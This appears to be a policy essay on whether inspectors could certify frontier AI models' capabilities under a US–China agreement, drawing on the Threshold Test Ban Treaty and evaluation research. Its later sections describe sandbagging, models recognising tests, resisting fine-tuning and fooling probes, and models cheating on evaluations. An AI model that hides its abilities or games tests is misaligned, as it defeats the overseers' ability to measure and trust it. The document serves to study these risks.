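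Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a usable red line, which is fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which AI assists people. They say that most projections give such a project months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to disrupt it. If those projections prove wrong, states could use inspection and other forms of transparency to enforce earlier red lines that leave more room for error.

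Their more important argument is that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example, but they expect governments to clarify their meaning through continuing talks. If talks fail, the other side would learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far.

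This is a good argument for keeping the threshold vague in a threat, but it does not help much with certificates. A government can benefit from leaving its rival unsure about what would provoke an attack, but an inspector has to pass or fail a model, and the inspected state needs to know beforehand what will pass. Courts can apply a vague standard like "reasonable" because the parties have to accept a judge's ruling, and the United States and China have no such judge.

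Events at Anthropic also support the worry about salami slicing. If METR's guess is right, AI already accounts for most of the acceleration there. But people still work alongside it, so the company has not reached the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. It may soon reach that line through small steps. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, AI systems will be so good at research that a company would rather keep them than the best human team.

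### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country could measure yields well at the time. The two governments needed a limit, but the exact number was arbitrary.

Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far away. Seismologists used a formula of the form

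*m* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude of the tremor, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the site. With *b* at about 0.75, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. In the 1980s, the usual figure for the overall uncertainty was a factor of two, so that a test at exactly the legal limit could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. The two governments had foreseen some trouble of this kind, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

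The constant *a* caused the most serious dispute. American scientists knew its value well for their own test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, weakens them less, so an explosion there produces a larger tremor than an equal one in Nevada. If an analyst underestimates the difference in *a* by 0.3, a legal 150-kiloton test appears to be about 375 kilotons.

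Starting in 1984, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit. Seismologists, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, objected that the government had not allowed enough for the geology. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

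The two countries then carried out a Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988, Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk. Besides recording seismic waves, they lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. They could then check the seismic formula against an estimate that did not depend on distant tremors. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that provided for such on-site measurements, and the treaty came into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

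Supporters of AI certificates can take some encouragement from this. The limit was arbitrary and the measurements were poor, but both sides found the limit acceptable, and joint experiments helped settle a years-long argument. American and Chinese evaluators could similarly test the same openly available model, each using their own methods, and compare the results.

Such an experiment would help less with AI. Once scientists have calibrated the formula for a test site, they can use it for the next explosion there, because the rock stays the same. Evaluators who agree about one model may still misjudge the next, because its developer may have trained it differently. The uncertainty is also much larger. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve, compared with a factor of four for the seismic estimates. A time horizon also depends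 on which tasks the evaluators choose, whereas yield is a single physical quantity.

American seismologists could also record a Soviet nuclear test without anyone's permission, because the seismic waves crossed the border, but inspectors can test a secret AI model only if its owner hands it over.

Above all, the treaty limited explosions, not weapons. Both countries kept warheads far more powerful than 150 kilotons, and neither had to prove that it couldn't build them. An AI certificate, however, would have to establish what a model could do if its owner tried. A cap on something a developer does, such as how much computing power it uses in a training run, would be closer to the 150-kiloton limit.

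## Why a test can miss what a model is able to do

Inspectors may certify a model that is over the agreed threshold because they have not found the best way to use it. This can happen even when the states have agreed on a set of tasks to measure the threshold, the inspected state hands over the right model and answers every question truthfully, and neither its engineers nor the model conceals what the model can do.

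A model may fail a test because it had unclear instructions, too few tools or too little time, so its score is only a lower bound on its ability. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what the model did in the test and what it could have done if testers had drawn out its abilities better.

A test can greatly understate what a model is able to do. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 per cent on a standard benchmark for exploiting buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime then built a better scaffold, which raised the model's success rate to 71 per cent, and with several attempts the model exploited every flaw in the set, as Barnett and Thiergart recount. An inspector who relied on the first score would have badly underestimated the model, even though nobody had cheated.

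Even a pass shows that a model has an ability only if the model solved the task as intended. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes models that passed tests in unintended ways. On a public set of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI, which tests advanced models, identified three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 found the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Inspectors could prevent this by cutting off the model's internet access during the test.

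### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Elicitation usually starts with the prompt. In its guidelines, METR (2024) sorts a model's failures by how easily more work could fix them. "Spurious" failures include cases where the model refuses on ethical grounds, acts as if it can't use the internet when it can, or submits unchecked work with most of its time left. Adding a few sentences to the prompt or doing a little fine-tuning often fixes these. "Real" failures, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix.

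Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the model's performance as much as they can on one set of tasks, then score it on a separate set. If a failure in the final run is spurious, they fix the problem and try again or count the attempt as a success, but real failures stand. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with this method.

Inspectors can improve their prompts just by sending text to the model and reading its replies, though full logs make it easier to see why an attempt failed. Refusals can be harder to overcome. Inspectors may need a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse, or the means to train one themselves.

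Inspectors also have to choose tools and a scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models. In the simplest, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In another, the model plays three roles, planning the work, doing it and rating the progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Starace gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts at each of 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

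On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so its structure may not explain the whole effect. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from a change of scaffold on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

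METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), however, reports no significant difference in performance between those two scaffolds and METR's general-purpose ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex, respectively, for programming with their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5 per cent. One likely reason is that people normally use these products interactively. For example, GPT-5 ended many of its runs in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user.

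Inspectors can't tell in advance which scaffold will suit a model, so they have to try several, which requires connecting the model to their own software and test machines. They would also want the developer's best scaffold, which an honest developer could lend them.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them include at least one success is

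1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.87

or about 87 per cent. This helps an attacker only if somebody can recognise the success. A hacker who wants a particular file knows when he has it, but a chemist with 100 proposed recipes, about two of which work, still has to find out which two.

The attempts must also be independent. A 2 per cent average over many tasks could mean that the model has a small chance of solving each one, or that it always solves two in every hundred and never solves the rest. In the second case, further attempts would not solve any more tasks. Inspectors can distinguish these cases by repeating each task.

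Inspectors need to repeat a test many times to notice a rare success. If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, there is about an 82 per cent chance that ten attempts will all fail, and inspectors would need 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

In July 2026, the American institute and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One exercise, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, evaluators who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73 per cent chance of seeing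 no success.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI experiment on how much it helps a model to know whether its answers are right. Models could submit one answer after another to very hard academic questions. When a model was told only that its answer had been saved, the share of questions it got right at least once rose by 9.3 percentage points with further submissions. When it was told whether each answer was correct, the share rose by 25.2 points. A hacker gets this kind of feedback from the target itself, although a real target may also have defenders who notice the failed attempts.

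Inspectors can repeat a test without deeper access to the model, but they need many fresh copies of the test environment and a developer who does not limit their queries.

### The computing budget for each attempt

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually cap the number a model may use on a task. A model that reaches the cap fails, even if it was about to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues raised the cap for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI while keeping the same simple scaffold. The table gives the average gain in score compared with the usual cap.

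| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
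| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely from model to model, and the mathematics figure is based on only twelve problems. Gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large, but in medicine a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

Hacking is one of the areas where a higher token limit helps most. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million. An inspector who set the limit at 20 million would have concluded that none of them could complete it.

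According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs for it. A one-minute task takes thousands, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most to a rival.

The token cap also affects the time horizon, here the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The institute had estimated from the smaller budget that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. The larger budget makes the trend about 60 per cent steeper for models released over the past year.

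It is hard for inspectors to know when a test's budget is large enough. The success rates AISI measured rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain takes twice as much extra budget as the last. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in simulated attacks on networks, with no sign of levelling off. In tests capped at 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average. A government willing to spend $1 million on breaking into one important target could buy about 100,000 attempts at that price, or fewer, much longer ones.

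Inspectors therefore need a lot of computing power as well as permission to use the model. If the weights cannot leave the developer's data centre, the developer has to provide that power.

### Fine-tuning

An experiment by METR (2024) showed how much a model's performance can depend on training after the main run. METR gave several versions of GPT-4 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering science questions. The model straight out of the main training run succeeded on 5 per cent of them. After OpenAI's post-training, it succeeded on 30 per cent with the same basic scaffold.

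METR then tried to raise the 30 per cent success rate by adding better tools and having the model propose eight possible actions at each step. Another version of the model, trained on about 9,000 human ratings, chose the best one. The success rate rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was too small to be statistically significant. Inspectors would thus badly underrate a raw checkpoint if they tested it without fine-tuning, but further work may reveal less additional ability in a model that has already been competently trained.

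Fine-tuning changes the weights, so inspectors need either the weights or a training service that the developer runs. METR had only OpenAI's service, which let it train the model on examples of good answers but not with reinforcement learning. METR thought full access might produce substantially stronger results.

Inspectors also need suitable training examples. They might ask human experts to demonstrate tasks similar to those in the test, but this is expensive, and people's methods may not suit a model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* cites AI agents that checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts on the same research tasks. Training a model to imitate people could make it worse at such work.

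With enough training, inspectors may also teach a model a new ability and then fail the model for having it. The inspected state could reasonably object, but its rival could reply that the model was already dangerous if a few days of training could create that ability.

### What a well-funded inspectorate could do

Many of the largest gaps come from comparing a cheap test with a better one, so they may overstate the problem for an inspectorate with plenty of money and full access to the weights. Such an inspectorate could try many scaffolds, remove refusals, fine-tune the model and pay for very long attempts. If the inspected state is honest, its engineers could help. METR's results with GPT-4 and with Claude Code suggest that further work of this kind may eventually improve a model's measured performance only slightly. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its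 time horizon barely changed.

The inspectorate could also collect evidence about how much it had missed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show how much would be gained from further engineering. But inspectors could record the score after each week of elicitation and see whether it was still rising. METR recommends asking a second team to try to beat the first team's result. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by increasing the budget until further increases no longer helped a model complete harder tasks.

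Inspectors could solve much of the problem of rare successes by paying for more trials. If a model fails a task 149 times in a row, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate under those conditions is no more than 2 per cent. But at a 2 per cent success rate, an attacker who can try 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that 100 attempts would give him no more than a 10 per cent chance, inspectors would need more than 2,800 failures in a row. At $10 per trial, that would cost about $28,000 per task, which is cheap by the standards of arms control.

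The inspectors could then add a safety margin for any capabilities they had still missed. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power would. Cautious inspectors might therefore certify a model only if they would also expect one trained with twenty times the computing power to pass. But the figure of twenty covers only the elicitation methods researchers have tried so far.

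### Whether anyone can show that the gap is bounded

A safety margin is reliable only if the gap cannot be larger than the margin, and nobody has a general way to show this. The 2,800 failures put an upper bound on the model's success rate with one particular prompt, scaffold and budget. That bound does not apply to a different scaffold, because statistical confidence depends on a random sample, and inspectors cannot randomly sample from all the possible ways of using a model.

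McFadyen and colleagues caution that even when a model's score has stopped rising, another scaffold may reveal further gains. The token budget that counts as generous has also risen quickly. In METR's 2024 experiment, performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. Two years later, all ten models that AISI tested on a set of capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. AISI finds that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking. Rivals are particularly worried about these areas.

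Inspectors might settle for a more modest bound, which Barnett and Thiergart allow for misuse, on what particular people could get the model to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that this requires comparing the inspectors' labour and skill with those people's. A team of 100 full-time specialists is probably better at elicitation than any lone terrorist, so if the team fails, the terrorist will probably fail too. A state is much harder to match, but an honest one could lend the inspectors its best AI developers. The certificate would then mean that the people who know the model best had tried and failed, though it would not cover methods invented later.

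Evaluators can test their skill by training a model to conceal an ability it is known to have, then asking a team to recover it. If the team succeeds, its methods deserve more trust. But this can only show that the team recovers abilities somebody has already seen. If no one has ever drawn an ability out of any model, evaluators have no known result to compare with.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how states could prove that they had tested the right model without exposing its secrets. They warn that even if engineers solve this problem, the science of evaluation may be too immature to verify many important properties.

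Until that changes, a certificate would have to state how the inspectors ran the test, including the prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning, number of attempts and budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A rival's engineers could then judge whether they would have gotten more out of the model, and the treaty could give them a fixed period to try.

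## Telling a weak model from one that hides its strength

The rival's engineers might spend that whole period on a model trained to fail. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging", a word from sport for playing worse than one can in order to gain an advantage later.

A developer can sandbag by training a model to look weak. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A model may also sandbag without being trained to if it notices that it is being tested, for instance to avoid retraining.

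Between rival states, sandbagging by the developer is the greater worry, because the inspected state gains from a low score and its engineers can rehearse the inspection on their own copy of the model. Harack and colleagues describe how such a state might cheat. It discovers a better training method, keeps it secret, and uses it to build an unusually strong model. It then trains the model to hide the extra ability from anyone without a password. Inspectors see a model about as good as they would expect from publicly known methods, so they have no reason to be suspicious of the score.

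A government that hides a model's ability needs people who know about it, because the ability is useless if no one can unlock it. Scher and Thiergart recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protection, either of which might expose the scheme. Neither would help if the model had held back on its own. The engineers would sincerely tell the inspectors that it was weak, and both governments would rely on the same false score. The inspected state might even guard the model less carefully than one it knew to be dangerous.

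### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

To test elicitation methods, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could tell good answers from bad, reinforcement learning still often worked.

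These models were small. Fine-tuning them on demonstrations with many mistakes recovered less of their hidden ability, however many demonstrations the researchers used. The researchers warned that fine-tuning might be unreliable if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of the people writing the demonstrations.

### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding something. An inspector does not know whether a model is hiding anything, and must also avoid accusing an honest state. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with both difficulties, run by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI.

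A red team prepared five models. Two hid some of their ability by imitating a weaker model, and the other three were harmless but had features meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team received the weights and had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The tasks included programming, difficult science questions and capture-the-flag hacking. For comparison, the blue team had a small model that it knew to be honest.

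In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. The table gives its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the model was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
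| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's answer counted as correct if it gave a sandbagging model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging, or a harmless model no more than 50 per cent. This rule probably led it to exaggerate. Without fine-tuning, the team was right about one of the five models. It caught Oak, but it raised false alarms about all three harmless models and declared Cedar, which was also sandbagging, the only one fit for release. With fine-tuning, it was right about two, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get on average. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also cleared Oak and still suspected the other two harmless models.

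Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to perform better and wrongly concluded that it was failing on purpose. A state that built a large but mediocre model might face the same accusation.

Reading transcripts had helped in a practice round, in which one model made some obviously deliberate mistakes, but Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they resembled a weaker model's. Prompts were also misleading, since some harmless models improved more with them than Cedar did.

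Access to the models' internals was more useful. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers trained here to detect a pattern of internal activity associated with dishonesty. The probes flagged Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not rely on them. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. This sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, but it also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging.

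Fine-tuning access helped the most. Training either sandbagging model on one correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore its full performance on that task. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking, and training Oak on other tasks had revealed nothing. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's hacking score rose by 35 percentage points, although sandbagging had lowered it by only 13. Fine-tuning also raised the science score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, and the increase may overstate how much ability it was hiding.

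Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it. This would suit inspectors, because a certificate concerns what a model can do, whatever the reason for a low score. They could routinely fine-tune every model and count the higher of its scores before and after fine-tuning, without accusing anyone of cheating.

Inspectors would still need demonstrations of each dangerous task. The blue team got its demonstrations from a stronger model. A government with the more advanced AI could do the same, but one that had fallen behind, and so had more to fear, might have to rely on human experts.

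If nobody can demonstrate a task, inspectors could use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's attempts. This fails if the model never makes a good attempt. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover hidden ability in some models trained to resist it, but fine-tuning on good examples did recover it. Another model could also tell the resisting models from weak ones by reading their work, though the researchers expect stealthier models to be harder to catch.

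Developers might also make fine-tuning much harder. Harack and colleagues note that researchers have had some success building models that resist it, as a safeguard against misuse. The same technique could deprive inspectors of their best method.

The auditing game was too small to give reliable detection rates, and it is hard to say whether a real inspection would be easier. An inspectorate could take more than 240 hours, and the extra time would probably have been enough to catch Oak. However, the game's rules barred the red team from training its models to fool probes, and those rules would not bind a state. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that models with passwords are easier to unlock than models that hold back for their own reasons.

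### What the answers alone reveal

Inspectors without access to the weights would have to look for signs of sandbagging in a model's answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from the study of human exams, using the answers of up to 192 models to estimate each question's difficulty. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones then stands out, even if its total score looks normal.

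At a setting that flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models, the detector caught 90 per cent of cases in which a model held back on one category of question, and 97 per cent of those in which a particular phrase triggered the behaviour. It caught only 35 per cent of cases in which the model held back on every question, because the answers looked much like those of an ordinary model at a different level of ability. If the detector did not flag a model, the odds that a phrase could trigger it to hold back would therefore fall by a factor of 30, but the odds that it was holding back on every question would fall by a factor of only about 1.4.

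Also comparing the model with its own earlier results raised the detection rate to at least 94 per cent for every kind. Inspectors seeing a secret model for the first time would have no earlier results. The experiment was also easier than an inspection, because the researchers only instructed the models to hold back. The experiment used safety benchmarks, which mostly measure how models respond to harmful requests, so it did not test whether the method can find a hidden skill.

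Asking a model whether it is hiding its strength is not a reliable test. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several ordinary models. Two versions of Meta's Llama falsely admitted to it, one on three questions and the other on six, while three other models made no false admissions. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that catches one fixed form of sandbagging may miss an adapted one, and that probes flagged 99 per cent of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models.

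### Models that recognise a test

A model can decide to hold back during tests only if it can tell tests from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models do this when asked, using 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

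The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. None was more recent than early 2026, so current models may do better still. The figures do not show how often a model would think of the question unprompted, though some certainly do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training.

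A model may also register the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of internal activity could tell the two apart in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

A model can recognise a test without sandbagging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But it mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. An arms inspector might have to withhold a certificate for the same reason, and a rival could easily assume that the model had failed.

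Inspectors could ask a model the same questions twice and look for a change in behaviour. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model first answers ordinary questions, then sees the ones it got right again with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A fall in its score suggests that it is holding back. The test works with harmless questions but may fail with dangerous ones. A request to break into a power station's control system looks dangerous even without the note, so the model may hold back both times.

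Inspectors would struggle to disguise an inspection, since the inspected state could tell the model that they were coming. AISI reported in December 2026 that advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Checking the score against the training method

Harack and colleagues suggest looking for sandbagging by estimating how well a model should perform. The inspected state declares the algorithm it used to train the model. Inspectors then use that algorithm to train several small models on data they know to be sound, with different amounts of computing power. They measure how performance improves with computing power, extend the trend to the amount used for the declared model, and compare the predicted score with the model's actual score.

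Suppose that three small models score 10, 20 and 30 per cent, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the last. If the trend continues, a model trained with a hundred times as much as the largest of them should score about 50 per cent. If the declared model was trained with that much but scores only 30, the state would need to explain the gap. Unlike a comparison with publicly known models, this check could expose a secret training method, because the small models would benefit from it too.

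Extrapolating from smaller models would work less well against a model like Oak, which hid one skill and otherwise behaved normally. Small models may be unable to do any of the hacking tasks that matter, which would leave inspectors with no trend to extend. A poor model could also fall short of the prediction without hiding anything, as Yew fell short of the blue team's expectations.

The state would also have to hand over the right algorithm, which may be its most valuable secret. Harack and colleagues think the small experiments could be run without revealing the code, but a rival would still learn from the results how good the method was. They are unsure whether skilled people with full access to the code and data could catch a well-hidden ability without extensive experiments of this kind.

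Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors would ideally have proof that a test would be reliable even if the developer or the model were sandbagging, but that this "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". Harack and colleagues suggest that states could depend less on such proof by capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest that anyone believes could pose a serious threat. A model within the limit would then probably be harmless even at full strength.

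## How a certified model can grow stronger

A model's full strength can also change after the test. A certificate records what inspectors got out of one set of weights on one date. Afterward, the inspected state's engineers can train the weights further. Without changing the weights, they can write a better scaffold, use more computing power on each task, or have many copies of the model work together. They can also use the model's answers to train a different model. AI companies do all of this to improve their products, so a certified model may cross the threshold without anyone meaning to deceive the inspectors.

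### Gains expressed as extra training

Inspectors who want to allow for growth have to compare very different improvements. Ten more points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller advance than ten more on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". They take a model trained with computation *C*, look at its score after the improvement, and estimate *C*′, the computation developers would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

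One of their examples is a system that generates many answers to a mathematics problem and has a second model pick the best. When researchers trained the second model to check every step of an answer instead of only the result, the score rose by about 8 percentage points. A version trained with about 200 times as much computation had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the better checking was worth

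200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8

times the training. The table gives some of their other estimates.

| Improvement | Tested on | Equivalent increase in training | One-off cost (share of original training) | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 times | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Search agent that tries, tests and revises its work | Programming | More than 10 times | None | About 80 times |
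| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 times | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | A range of tests | About 10 times | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on its own solutions, after a computer has checked them | Programming | More than 22 times | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements in the survey helped a model more than a fivefold increase in its original training would have, and the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as that training. In Anthropic's example, a company's training becomes nine times as effective each year. At that rate, a fivefold gain would equal about nine months of ordinary progress, and a twentyfold gain about sixteen months.

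These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen tests on which their methods did well. A huge gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. One early version of post-training improved instruction-following as much as training with more than 3,900 times the computation would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. The gains probably don't multiply when developers combine them. Developers also now build many of these improvements into a model before an inspector would see it, so the survey is better evidence that a model will improve after a test than of how much it will improve.

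### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning needs good examples, whereas reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. If a model succeeds at a task twice in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning may train it to succeed reliably.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) studied this with three small language models and artificial tasks that combined simple skills. Models that could perform every simple skill still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Modest teaching in how to combine the skills was enough to produce some successes, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly raises a model's chance of success on the first try. The chance of at least one success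 in many tries depended more on the scale of the main training run.

Inspectors could use this to forecast how a certified model might improve. If the model completes a dangerous task once in fifty attempts, it may soon do so nearly every time, so inspectors should treat rare successes as a warning even if the average score is well below the pass mark. A task that the model never completes is less worrying, but Qu's experiment suggests that some good demonstrations could enable the model to do it. A state that employs expert hackers can have them write the demonstrations.

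How much post-training can improve a model also seems to depend on the kind of ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from about 7,000 models to estimate the upper limit developers could expect to reach with a given amount of computation in the main training run. It sets the limit at the 98th percentile to exclude outliers. The paper fitted this limit to older models and checked it against newer ones. The limit barely moved on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in advanced mathematics as methods improved. Models with no post-training were already close to the limit on a test of knowledge but far below it in mathematics.

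So a model certified as lacking knowledge of virology might still lack it after much more training, while one certified as poor at mathematics might improve. Zhang and colleagues caution that a new kind of training could raise the limit in any subject.

### A worst-case test that found little growth

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI measured how much a determined attacker could increase its capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker with technical expertise, OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods and a seven-figure computing budget. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser,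 and separately on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

The biology training raised several scores substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. But most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had created training data for that skill.

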